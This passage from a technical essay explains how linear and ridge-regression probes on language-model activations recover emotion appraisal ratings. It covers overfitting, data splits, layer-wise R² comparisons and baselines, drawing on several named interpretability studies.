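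The fit to the training texts would not reveal the problem. Least squares leaves an average squared error of only σ²(n − d)/n on them, or about 0.02 of the variance, so the training R² would be around 0.98.

The table repeats the calculation for two larger training sets. The middle row is for 80% of the corpus. The last column is for a well-chosen ridge penalty, explained below.

| Training texts | Noise multiplier | Training R², least squares | Test R², least squares | Test R², best ridge penalty |
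|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 | 19.45 | 0.98 | −6.8 | 0.28 |
| 5,280 | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 20,480 | 1.11 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

For this design, least squares needs about 3,400 training texts just to match the score of guessing the mean. It needs more for a harder appraisal. If the true linear R² were 0.3, which is plausible for predictability given how poorly readers recover it, least squares would need about 6,800 texts to match that score, more than crowd-enVENT contains.

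### How real activations differ from this design

Real activations are not Gaussian, and their entries are strongly correlated. A few entries typically vary much more than the rest. Correlation does not help least squares, even though 2,048 correlated entries contain less independent information than 2,048 uncorrelated ones. The formula above holds for any pattern of correlation among Gaussian entries, because least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the activations. We can therefore transform correlated entries into uncorrelated ones without changing the test score.

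Correlation helps only if some directions have no variation, or so little that the software treats it as zero. The d in the formula is then the number of remaining directions. If the activations varied in only 200 directions and these contained all the linear information, then with 2,160 texts the noise multiplier would fall to 1.10 and the expected test R² would rise to 0.56.

Other departures from the design can push the score either way. Texts with unusually large activations have an outsized influence on the weights. Ratings are limited to the range from 1 to 5, so the noise can't have the same distribution for every event. The true relationship may also be curved, in which case the part that a straight line misses acts like extra noise. The calculation is therefore a reason to be careful about the number of texts and weights, but it doesn't predict any real probe's score.

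### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds a cost for large weights to the sum of squared errors:

Σ(rᵢ − v·xᵢ)² + λ(v₁² + … + v_d²)

The penalty strength λ is a number that researchers choose. The same derivation as before now gives

v = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀr

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any λ above zero the inverse exists, even with fewer texts than entries. The constant b normally has no penalty, because there is no reason to pull the average prediction towards zero.

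With a single entry, the formula reduces to v = Σxr/(Σx² + λ). Suppose three events have activations of −1, 0 and 1 and ratings of 1, 3 and 5. After we subtract the mean rating of 3, Σxr is 4 and Σx² is 2. Without a penalty, the weight is 2 and the probe predicts all three ratings exactly. With λ = 2, the weight falls to 1 and the predictions become 2, 3 and 4. The penalty worsens the fit to these three events, which is worthwhile only if the larger weight would have fitted noise.

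The benefit is clearer when entries are correlated. If two entries are almost identical, the weights (50, −49) and (0.5, 0.5) give almost the same predictions, since each pair adds up to 1. The squared weights add up to 4,901 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so ridge regression penalizes the first pair much more. The first pair would multiply any small difference between the two entries by about 50, and on a new text that difference may be meaningless.

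In general, we can describe the activations by a set of uncorrelated directions and let e be the sum of squared activations along one of them. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight in that direction by

e/(e + λ)

With λ = 100, a direction with e = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with e = 1 keeps about 1%. The variance of the least-squares weight is σ²/e, so the penalty shrinks the least reliable weights most. Correlation does help here, because it concentrates the variation in fewer directions and ridge gives little weight to the rest.

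For the Gaussian design with uncorrelated entries of equal variance, we can work out how much the best penalty recovers. Let p be the share of the true linear R² that the probe achieves. When n and d are both large, p is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(1 − p)(n/d − p) = p × (1 − R²_true)/R²_true

With 2,160 texts and a true R² of 0.6, p is 0.47, and the expected test R² is 0.47 × 0.6 = 0.28. This is much better than −6.8 but less than half of the 0.6 that the probe could reach with unlimited data. A well-tuned probe can therefore have a low R² because it was trained on too few texts.

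A penalty also introduces error. If the information about predictability lay in a direction along which activations vary little, ridge would suppress it together with the noise. Because the penalty shrinks some directions more than others, it changes the appraisal vector's direction as well as its length. Two researchers who use the same texts and activations but different penalties will therefore get different steering vectors.

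### Putting entries on the same scale

The size of an entry's weight depends on the scale of its values. Suppose two entries are equally useful for predicting pleasantness, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other has a standard deviation of 0.1. The second needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect on the prediction, so its squared weight adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty. The penalty then suppresses the second entry only because its values are on a smaller scale.

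Standardising removes this difference by subtracting each entry's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation s, so that every entry has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This generally changes the predictions of ridge regression but not those of plain least squares. Standardising may not help, because an entry that hardly varies may contain mostly noise, which standardising amplifies.

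Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure of this kind in *RAPTOR* for logistic probes, which predict a yes-or-no label instead of a rating. They calculate μ and s from the training texts only and apply the same values to all other texts. Including the test texts in the calculation would leak information about them into the fitting, although the effect is usually small for a mean or standard deviation.

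The fitted weights then refer to standardised activations, but steering adds a vector to the model's original ones. To convert a standardised weight w for one entry, Gao and colleagues divide it by that entry's standard deviation:

v = w/s

The constant also changes, from b to b minus the sum of v × μ over all entries. If we forget this conversion, the probe's predictions can still be correct because the software standardises each new activation first, but the steering vector points in the wrong direction.

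### Choosing the penalty and splitting the data

Researchers choose the penalty λ using a validation set held out from training, because the probe always fits the training texts best with no penalty. They fit the probe with a range of penalties and keep the one that does best on the validation texts. They compute the final score on a separate test set. Gao and colleagues use 64% of the texts for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. After choosing a penalty, they refit the probe on the training and validation texts together.

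These proportions would split the 2,740 correctly labelled texts into 1,754 for training, 438 for validation and 548 for testing. The training set would have fewer texts than the activation has entries, so plain least squares would not give a unique probe.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small corpus. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the texts outside the test set into five parts, fit the probe on four and calculate its error on the fifth. They repeat this until they have used each part once for validation, then choose the penalty with the lowest average error. They must redo the standardisation in each round, with only the four parts that they fit the probe on.

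Choosing the penalty on the test set would inflate the score, because each test score is partly luck and the highest of many tends to be a lucky one. The same applies to choosing the layer and the activation site. Someone who fits 48 probes for pleasantness and reports the best test R² has used the test set to choose a probe, even if each probe's penalty was chosen properly. Gao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer on the validation set as well.

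A random split of crowd-enVENT would also usually put texts by the same writer in both the training and test sets, because each writer contributed almost three texts on average. A probe could then score better by recognising a writer's style and typical ratings. Assigning all of a writer's texts to the same set prevents this. The mix of emotions should also be similar in both sets, but only six shame texts remain after filtering, so a 20% test set would contain about one.

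Gao and colleagues compared probes with a tuned penalty to probes with a fixed, fairly weak one, on six language models and six sets of labelled texts. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across all layers. The gain depended heavily on the task. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it was 7.4 points for detecting hate speech (from 67.6% to 75.0%) but only 0.7 points for a dataset about cities, on which probes with the fixed penalty were already 93.7% accurate.

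They also tested how much the fitted direction depended on the particular texts. They refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the labelled texts, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for those with the fixed penalty. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other gave more stable directions across layers but was about 7 points less accurate than the tuned probes, so a stable direction does not necessarily predict well. These results concern yes-or-no labels, but a regression on 1-to-5 ratings has the same shortage of texts relative to weights.

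Tak and colleagues' paper doesn't state the split proportions, the fitting method, or whether the probes had a penalty. Anyone repeating the experiment can look for these settings in the authors' released code. The paper reports strong appraisal signals in the later layers, which would be surprising for plain least squares on about 2,160 texts. The probes may have had a penalty, or the authors may have fitted them by gradual adjustment and stopped early, which also keeps weights small. They may also have used more texts than passed the filter.

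## Comparing R² across layers and activation sites

Tak and colleagues report that held-out R² follows the same pattern for all six appraisals they probed in Llama 3.2 1B. It is low in the early layers, rises towards the middle of the model, and does not increase significantly after layer 10. At any given layer, probes on the feed-forward output and probes on the hidden state have similar R².

Tak and colleagues plot these scores as line charts without printing the values. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.8, so the best score is presumably below 0.8. Anyone who needs exact figures for pleasantness or predictability would have to rerun the released code. The paper also doesn't define "significant" here, and it describes no statistical test or confidence intervals for these scores.

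According to the main text, appraisal signals are strongly present towards the final layers. The appendix adds that the information begins to consolidate around the middle layers. Both descriptions fit a curve that rises until layer 10 and then stays level, though the main text alone could suggest that R² keeps climbing to the end. A high R² at layer 16 therefore doesn't show that the model evaluates the event in its last layers, because the probe could already predict the rating about as well at layer 10.

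### Why the early layers score low

Every prompt ends with "Answer:", so the last token's initial vector h(0) contains no information about the event, and a probe can do no better than predict the mean training rating. This gives an R² of 0 on the training texts and usually slightly below 0 on the test texts, whose mean rating is a little different.

Attention in layer 1 is the first step that can bring information about the event to the last token. At this point the vectors at the other tokens still represent single words, so attention can deliver little more than a weighted mixture of words. That may be enough to detect "delicious", but not to work out who did what. "A housemate came at me with a knife" and "I came at a housemate with a knife" contain almost the same words, yet other-agency should be high for the first and low for the second. The model has to combine the words into an event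 at the earlier tokens before the last token can receive the result. This takes several layers, and attention in layer l can only use vectors that have passed through l − 1 layers.

The question and the solved examples also take up attention. The weights that an attention head (one of 32 units that compute attention in parallel in each layer of this model) gives to all tokens add up to 1. If only a tenth of this total goes to the event description, differences between events are a tenth as large in the head's output as they would be with full attention. Plain least squares can compensate with probe weights ten times larger, but ridge regression penalizes such large weights.

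For every text and layer, Tak and colleagues recorded the three tokens that received the most attention from the last token in each head. In the early layers, these were mostly punctuation and other parts of the prompt's format. Emotionally important words from the event descriptions, such as "married" or "pregnant", first appeared among the most frequent of these tokens at layer 9. In the last few layers, the last token attended mainly to itself. Activation patching, which here replaced attention outputs with those from another text, also changed the model's answer most successfully around layers 9 to 11.

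These results fit the rise in R² up to layer 10. The top three tokens are incomplete evidence, though, because a head could attend weakly to each of 20 words and still pass on a good deal of information about the event.

### Running totals and single contributions

Adding up the layer equation from the first layer to layer l gives

h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)]

Since h(0) is the same for every text, everything the last token's hidden state contains about the event comes from the attention and feed-forward outputs. Suppose attention in layer 9 adds 2 to one entry of the hidden state for pleasant events and −2 for unpleasant ones, and no other layer changes this entry. A probe on the hidden state could then distinguish the two kinds of event at layer 9 and every later layer, while a probe on the attention output might succeed only at layer 9. If later layers left the information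 in place, we would expect the hidden-state R² curve to be level.

Later layers can also remove information, lowering the hidden state's R². A feed-forward output of −2 for pleasant events and 2 for unpleasant ones would cancel the signal completely. An output unrelated to pleasantness would act as noise, and if it had the same variance as the signal, the R² available from that entry alone would fall from 1 to 0.5.

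The feed-forward output is also a single contribution, but its R² is similar to the hidden state's, probably because the feed-forward network's input, h(l−1) + a(l), contains everything that has accumulated at the last token. The network's output can vary with pleasantness even if earlier layers computed pleasantness and the output adds nothing new, so a high R² at this site doesn't show that the feed-forward network computed the appraisal. For emotion labels, Tak and colleagues found that attention outputs followed the same upward trend, but their scores were more dispersed across the layers.

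Differences in scale can distort comparisons between layers and sites. Hidden states tend to get larger in later layers as contributions add up, so the same ridge penalty has a weaker effect there. R² could then rise from layer to layer even if every layer were equally informative. Researchers can prevent this by standardising the activations or by tuning the penalty separately for each layer and site.

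### Linear and non-linear probes

The accuracy of the emotion probes on Llama 3.2 1B also levelled off around layer 10. Tak and colleagues then replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer. The network was considerably more accurate than the linear probe in the early layers, but its accuracy also peaked around layer 10. Some information about the emotion had therefore reached the last token by the early layers, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

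This could happen with negation, for example. Suppose one entry x is 1 for a good outcome word such as "pass" and −1 for a bad one such as "fail", and another entry y is −1 if the sentence negates the word and 1 otherwise.

| Event | x | y | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I passed | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| I failed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| I didn't pass | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| I didn't fail | −1 | −1 | 5 |

The pleasantness is 3 + 2xy, but the best linear formula in x and y predicts 3 for all four events, so its R² is 0. A network with one hidden layer can compute the product and reach an R² of 1. If a later layer of the language model computed xy and stored it in a separate entry, a linear probe would also reach 1 there. Linear R² would then rise from 0 to 1 between the two layers even though both contained the same information.

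In this example, the non-linear probe computed the effect of negation itself, so its success in an early layer doesn't show that the language model had already computed it. Appendix E reports only linear probes for the appraisals. Their low scores in early layers could mean either that the activations did not yet contain the information or that they contained it in a non-linear form.

The later part of the emotion curve is less informative than it looks. Because Tak and colleagues kept only texts the model labelled correctly, the label was also the word the model was about to choose. The model computes its next-word scores from the final hidden state with an almost linear formula, so a linear probe should be able to recover the label there. The model's output doesn't require appraisal ratings to be linearly recoverable there, although the emotion label alone would allow a fair guess at pleasantness.

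Emotion accuracy rose over the last five tokens, but some of the increase could come from having more of the text, since the earlier positions came before the end of the event description. This can't explain any difference between "Answer" and the colon, because both come after the whole description.

### How the instruction changes the curve

Studies of other prompts and texts have found emotion at different depths. Di Palma and colleagues located it in the early layers of Llama models and Tak and colleagues in the middle ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that the prompts and datasets were responsible. They fitted probes for six emotions to the last token's hidden states in five Llama and Gemma models, using four prompts:

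- the text with no instruction;
- an instruction to identify the emotion;
- a longer version of this instruction;
- an instruction followed by solved examples.

The longer instruction was within one token of the length of the prompt with examples, to check whether length alone made a difference.

Their experiments include Llama 3.2 1B on crowd-enVENT, the model and corpus behind the appraisal probes. The table gives test accuracy at six of the 16 layers. (They number the layers from 0, and the table from 1.)

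| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Short instruction | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Long instruction | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and examples | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The prompt with solved examples is closest to the one Tak and colleagues used, and it gives a similar curve. Accuracy reaches 0.78 at layer 9 and never exceeds 0.80. These results from a separate set of probes support the main finding, though the probes predict emotion labels rather than appraisals.

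Without an instruction, the probe is more accurate than with the short instruction up to layer 8, but its accuracy does not improve after that. The early advantage may come from the choice of token. Without an instruction, the last token is probably part of the event description, so even its initial vector could contain some information about the event. In the later layers, inferring an emotion is not particularly necessary, because the model only has to predict how the text might continue.

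The long instruction is harder to explain because it has the same purpose as the short one, but its curve looks much more like the one with no instruction. By layer 16, it is 0.11 below the short instruction's curve. Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that length alone can't account for the benefit of solved examples.

Tak and colleagues had reported consistent results across four prompt templates, but all four contained the same two solved examples and ended with "Answer:". The templates differed in whether they asked a question, how they phrased the request and whether they listed the possible emotions. The test therefore did not include the changes that mattered most in the later study.

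The layer at which a model appears to represent emotion can also depend on the dataset and the prompt. Without an instruction, probes on Llama 3.2 1B reached an accuracy of 0.91 by layer 5 on passages that a language model had written to express an emotion, but never exceeded 0.56 on tweets. With the short instruction, accuracy on tweets rose almost to the end of the model and peaked at 0.82 in layer 15.

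Neither study varied the instruction for appraisal ratings. A simple test would be to ask the model "How predictable was this event?" instead of asking for an emotion, then refit the predictability probe at every layer. If R² rose sharply, a low score under the emotion prompt would reflect the model's task rather than a limit on what it could infer from the text.

### Word ratings in ten models

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using ridge regression to predict 58 properties of words, including valence, arousal (how intense an emotion a word evokes), concreteness and frequency. It compares five decoders, which, like Llama, can use only earlier tokens, and five encoders, such as BERT, which can also use later ones.

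They obtained each word's activation in three ways: giving the model the word alone, placing it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and averaging its activations over 50 ordinary sentences. For every combination of property, model, layer and method, they drew 4,000 words at random and ran five-fold cross-validation, then repeated this ten times.

Adding context raised R² for all 58 properties, with the median up by 0.106. The curves across layers were more variable and peaked later for words on their own, while scores with context stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the model. Whether a study includes context could therefore change its conclusion about where in the model a property is easiest to predict.

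These flat curves are consistent with the steep rise for appraisals because the two studies probe different tokens. Tikhomirova and Wulff probe the word itself, where the initial vector already identifies the word or its parts, so a probe can partly predict the valence of "delicious" before attention has added information from other tokens. The appraisal study probes the colon after "Answer", where a probe can't predict appraisals of the event until attention has brought in information about it.

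The study's main measure is selectivity, the R² on the real ratings minus the R² after shuffling the ratings among the words. The shuffled R² was between −0.58 and −0.01. The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. In decoders, only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the layers, compared with the 20% expected if they were evenly spread. Selectivity in these late layers was on average 0.07 below its maximum.

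For encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 7.4% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.7% by ordinary R². One possible reason is that selectivity can favour layers where the probe overfits more. Suppose two layers both have an R² of 0.40 on the real ratings, but R² on shuffled ratings is −0.05 at one and −0.30 at the other. Their selectivities are 0.45 and 0.70, although the probe predicts the real ratings equally well at both. Ordinary R² is therefore worth plotting next to selectivity.

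The order in which properties peaked was more stable across models than the layers at which they peaked. Frequency and other usage properties peaked early, while valence, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. With the averaged activations, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of models of the same type. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* similarly found that the emotion signal emerges early and peaks mid-network.

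In Qwen3-32B, scores peaked sharply in the middle layers and fell steeply towards the first and last layers, whereas in the encoder RoBERTa-Large they were high across a wide range of layers. Late layers also seem to lose more information about words than about the events used with the appraisal probes. This could be because the next word in an ordinary sentence has little to do with the valence of the current one, while the next word after "Answer:" is an emotion.

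### Appraisals in single attention heads

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) also probes appraisals, in larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) but with a different kind of activation. It uses PEACE-Reviews, a set of 1,400 personal accounts of buying or using a product. The people who wrote these accounts had rated 20 appraisals, including pleasantness, expectedness and several forms of responsibility. The study is mainly about how trustworthy an account seems to readers.

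Yeo and colleagues converted each five-point rating to two classes, with 1 and 2 as "low" and 3 to 5 as "high". They fitted a separate probe to the last-token output of every attention head in every layer, before the layer combines its heads into a(l). In Llama 3.1 8B, each head's output has 128 entries, compared with 4,096 in the hidden state. With 1,120 training texts, a probe on one head is far less prone to overfitting. It could therefore score higher than a probe on the full attention output even if the full output contained more information.

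For each appraisal, the paper reports the best F1 score over all layers and heads. Fairness, certainty, one's own accountability and relevance to one's goals had strong scores in all three models, while difficulty and control by circumstances had weaker ones. These results suggest that linear probes can detect appraisal information in models other than Llama 3.2 1B and in texts other than crowd-enVENT.

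The ranking of appraisals is hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common each class is. If a share p of the accounts is "high" and a probe labels every account "high", then

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

A probe that labels every account high has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the accounts are high and 0.82 if 70% are, even though it has learned nothing from the text. Since a rating of 3 counts as high, some appraisals may have many more high ratings than others.

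Taking the best of many heads also inflates the score. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 probes for each property. The test set contained 280 accounts, a fifth of the total. If the two classes were equally common and no head contained any information about the property, each probe's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best of 1,024 independent probes would then reach about 60% by chance. The heads are not independent, so the figure would be somewhat lower.

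For trustworthiness, the best heads reached 66.5% in Llama (layer 24), 66.9% in Mistral (layer 32) and 61.8% in Qwen (layer 25). The Llama and Mistral scores are well above what luck should produce, but the margin for Qwen is small. With so many similar heads, another one could easily come out best on a slightly different test set.

Yeo and colleagues also probed the hidden state after the attention and feed-forward steps. Trustworthiness was at least as easy to predict there as from single heads, which fits the idea that the hidden state accumulates the heads' contributions. Neural-network probes were only slightly better than linear ones. Tak and colleagues found a large gain in early layers, but the two comparisons involve different models, activations and properties.

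### Reading a layer curve

Small differences between layers need confidence intervals. For a test set of n texts, the standard error of R² is roughly

2R(1 − R²)/√n

where R is the square root of R². With 548 test texts, a fifth of the correctly labelled ones, an R² of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. If we treated two layers as separate experiments, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.04, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance.

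But the two layers share the same test texts, so a text that is hard to predict at one layer is usually hard at the other. We can use this by comparing the errors text by text. If e_A and e_B are the errors at layers A and B, and s² is the variance of the test ratings, then

R²_A − R²_B = average of (e_B² − e_A²)/s²

If the variance of the ratings is 2 and the differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in R² is 0.5/(2 × √548), or about 0.01, a quarter of the earlier figure. A gap of 0.05 would then be clear evidence that one layer does better. For crowd-enVENT, resampling whole writers instead of texts would be a safer way to calculate the interval, since errors on the same writer's texts may be correlated.

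This interval accounts only for the choice of test texts. A different training set would also give a different probe, so researchers should refit the probe on several splits, as the word study does with ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. This gives 50 scores for each layer, but the scores are not independent because the splits share many of the same words. Dividing their standard deviation by √50 would therefore make the interval too narrow.

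Layer numbers are hard to compare between models of different depths. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes layer 10 of 16 comparable to layer 20 of 32, but performance curves plotted against it still differ between models. In Maheswaran and Desarkar's results for crowd-enVENT with solved examples, accuracy first came within 0.02 of its maximum at layer 9 of 16 (56%) in Llama 3.2 1B and at layer 13 of 32 (41%) in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model reached this point later by layer number but earlier by relative depth, so reporting both avoids a misleading impression.

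The single best layer is a poor summary of a flat curve. Tikhomirova and Wulff also calculate a centre of mass, which is the average relative depth of all layers, weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds the lowest one. Suppose that a four-layer model has scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The weights are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the centre of mass is

(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1)/1.4 = 0.77

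The best layer is the fourth if the last score rises to 0.61 and the third if it falls to 0.59, but the centre of mass stays at 0.77 in both cases. A long plateau pulls the centre of mass towards the end of the model, so it does not show at which layer the information first becomes available. To show this, researchers can report the first layer whose score comes within a stated distance of the maximum.

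With solved examples, every layer of Llama 3.2 1B from the ninth to the last was within 0.03 of the best emotion accuracy. A range like this supports a claim about depth better than the highest of 16 scores does, and it would be more likely to replicate on new texts.

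## Checking what the probe has picked up

A probe can predict an appraisal from anything in the activation that correlates with it. If the activation encodes "anger", the probe can predict low pleasantness and high other-agency even if the model has evaluated neither. It can also predict how foreseeable an event was from the topic, since exam results are usually easier to foresee than car accidents, or from a single word such as "suddenly". If writers blame other people for bad events more often than they credit them for good ones, a probe could predict other-agency partly from general valence.

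The emotion label is the most serious of these alternatives for Tak and colleagues. They probe the token from which the model produces an emotion word. They probably used only the filtered texts, in which case that word was always the writer's own label, and a probe on a late layer could do well just by recovering that label.

### How much the emotion label explains

The simplest baseline predicts a text's rating from its emotion label alone, using the mean rating of the training texts with that label. Its R² is roughly L, the share of the rating variance that the labels explain.

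For pleasantness, L is large. Troiano and colleagues' mean ratings for the emotions have a standard deviation of 1.33, or a variance of 1.77. If all the pleasantness ratings together have a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.7, as assumed earlier, the labels explain 61% to 79% of the variance. A single human reader reached only about 0.44 to 0.55, even after rescaling. A probe that recovered only the writer's emotion could therefore predict pleasantness better than a human reader.

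The table compares the labels with a probe, using illustrative figures. The 0.76 lies within the range just estimated, but the 0.15 and both probe scores are invented.

| | Pleasantness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the emotion labels (L) | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| R² of the probe | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Variance the labels leave (1 − L) | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Probe's gain over the labels | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gain as a share of what the labels leave | 8% | 12% |

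The predictability probe has a much lower R² than the pleasantness probe, but it is better evidence of a signal specific to the appraisal. It removes 12% of the error that the labels leave, compared with 8% for pleasantness. Its gain is also harder to attribute to chance. The difference in R² between two layers, compared earlier on the same 548 test texts, had a standard error of about 0.01. If the standard error is similar here, the gain of 0.10 for predictability is ten standard errors, and the gain of 0.02 for pleasantness is two.

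We can also measure how well the probe distinguishes events with the same label. To get this within-emotion R², we subtract each emotion's mean from the ratings and from the predictions, and then score what remains. It is related to the ordinary R² by

1 − R² = B + (1 − L)(1 − R²_within)

where B is the error in the probe's average prediction for each emotion, as a share of the total variance. If B is 0, the pleasantness probe has a within-emotion R² of 0.08. But if its averages are somewhat wrong and B is 0.06, the within-emotion R² must be 0.33 for the total to reach 0.78. The percentages in the table are therefore minimums, and it is better to calculate the within-emotion R² directly.

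A low within-emotion R² is hard to interpret. Joyful events have a mean pleasantness of 4.7 out of 5, so most of them must be rated 4 or 5, and the choice between the two may depend more on the writer's habits than on the event. Also, if the model computes the emotion from the appraisals, the two share information, and controlling for the emotion discards some of the appraisal signal.

Even a high within-emotion R² could reflect only emotion, because an activation can encode a mixture that a single-word label misses, such as mostly anger with some sadness. Two texts labelled anger could then differ in predicted pleasantness because one is closer to sadness. A stricter baseline would predict the rating from the model's own scores for the 13 emotion labels. If this baseline did as well as the probe, there would be no evidence that the probe had picked up anything beyond those emotion scores.

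### What the filter does

Keeping only the texts whose emotion the model labels correctly can make the emotion labels look more informative than they are. Suppose four joyful events have pleasantness ratings of 5, 5, 3 and 3, and four events that caused anger have ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 3. The labels explain half the variance in the ratings. If the model mislabels the four events rated 3, the filter leaves only 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the labels explain all the variance. A probe that recovered only the label would have an R² of 0.5 on all eight events and 1 on the filtered set.

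Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had a milder version of this problem in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a study of how language models judge the responsibility and blame of people in short stories. They kept only the questions that two psychology experts had answered identically, which removed 13.2% of them. They still warn that this filter may have favoured clearer and less contentious cases. Tak and colleagues' filter removed 58% of the texts for Llama 3.2 1B, and it depended on the answers of the model under study.

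Because the filter keeps only texts where the model's answer matches the writer's label, we also can't tell which of the two a probe's predictions follow. They differ in the other 3,860 texts. For example, if the model answered "sadness" for the writer who was proud of organising a funeral, a probe that recovered the model's answer would predict very low pleasantness, whatever the writer's own rating. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fit the probe to texts of both kinds and score it separately on each.

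### Shuffled ratings and control tasks

Shuffling the ratings, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did in their study of words, checks the fitting procedure. Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled ratings, including the choice of layer, also shows how high a probe can score by chance. But shuffling breaks every link between the ratings and the text, so a much higher score on the real ratings shows only that the activation contains something related to the appraisal, which could still be the emotion label.

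A variant would shuffle the ratings only among training texts with the same emotion, so that a probe could still learn each emotion's average rating but not the differences between events within that emotion. In the illustrative example, such a probe could reach about 0.76 for pleasantness. The gap between its score and the ordinary probe's would reflect information beyond the emotion label.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which a probe is trained on random targets that it could memorise. For appraisals, we could assign each writer a random number and use it as the rating for all their texts. If a probe predicted these numbers on new texts by the same writers, it would be using information that identifies the writers. A low score would make memorisation of writers an unlikely explanation for the result on the real ratings, but would not show whether the probe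 had picked up valence or emotion.

A study of pain and pleasure shows why shuffling is worthwhile. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, told Gemma 2 9B to choose a number from 1 to 3 and earn that many points. In some prompts choosing 3 would bring pain, and in others choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Their probes separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 1.00 from the first or second layer onwards. (AUC is the probability that a random pleasure prompt gets a higher score than a random pain prompt, so 0.5 is chance.)

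However, they fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts. The formats they describe give only 36 different prompts, with ten numerical and eight verbal intensities each for pain and pleasure. An activation in this model has 3,584 entries, and in that many dimensions a linear probe can separate 36 points almost regardless of how they are divided into two groups. Probes fitted to shuffled labels would probably have scored close to 1.00 as well.

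### Word counts and untrained models

A bag-of-words baseline predicts the rating using only the number of times each word occurs. If a probe on the activations does no better, individual words may explain its success. Bianco and Shiller's baseline, which also counted pairs of neighbouring words, had an AUC of 0.259, or 0.741 with its predictions reversed.

This result is puzzling because only the pain prompts contain the word "pain", so a word-count model fitted and scored on the same prompts should have separated them perfectly. An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the baseline was faulty or was scored differently, and Bianco and Shiller don't explain it. The gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain more than vocabulary. Bianco and Shiller interpret the probes only as evidence that the distinction is linearly accessible, not that it is independent of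 the wording.

Yu and colleagues used a character-level version of this baseline, which counts fragments of three to five characters and gives more weight to rarer ones. Their probes predicted five factors in blame: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation. In Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, probes trained on activations predicted these factors better than the baseline did across most layers. They report no consistent advantage for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B or Llama 3.2 1B. Tak and colleagues also used Llama 3.2 1B for their appraisal probes, but with different texts and targets.

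Even the favourable comparisons are less strict than they seem. Yu and colleagues took the fragments only from the story, but a separate question names the person to judge. In one story, a soldier knows about workers inside a building but a general does not. The fragments are identical for both men, so the baseline has to predict the same foreknowledge for each. A fairer baseline would include the question.

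For crowd-enVENT, outperforming word counts would show that the probe uses more than the presence of particular words in the training texts, but not that the model had understood the event. If "scrumptious" never occurs in the training texts, a bag-of-words model has no weight for it, but the probe may still handle it because the language model's activations may place it close to "delicious". Averaging the model's initial word vectors would be a stronger baseline, because these contain such similarities but no information about who did what.

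Another option is to train a probe on the activations of a model with the same design but random weights. This model still mixes information from different words, so the probe may recover some ratings. If a probe on the trained model does much better, the difference comes from what that model learned in training. At "Answer:", an untrained model typically spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so its activations there are likely to resemble a scrambled word count. This makes the baseline easy to beat, and beating it doesn't show whether the probe has picked up a learned appraisal or a learned emotion.

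### Holding out whole topics

A random split puts texts about exams, births and accidents in both the training and test sets, so a probe can learn the typical rating for each topic. Grouped splits prevent this by putting all texts on a topic in the same set.

Yu and colleagues wrote stories of eight types, including traffic accidents, food allergies and drownings. For each type, they trained a probe on the other seven and tested it on the one left out. For example, they left out all the company stories together, whether they concerned ordinary interactions, a supervisor's responsibility or a chain of command. They also fitted separate probes for Chinese and English, so that no translation of a test story could end up in the training set.

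In Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models, accuracy was close to 90% for intention and obligation, where chance was 50%. It was lower for foreknowledge, the factor closest to predictability, especially in the two smallest models. These figures also include a second set of stories, based on Reddit posts, which Yu and colleagues split at random. The results therefore don't show exactly how well the probes did on new types of story.

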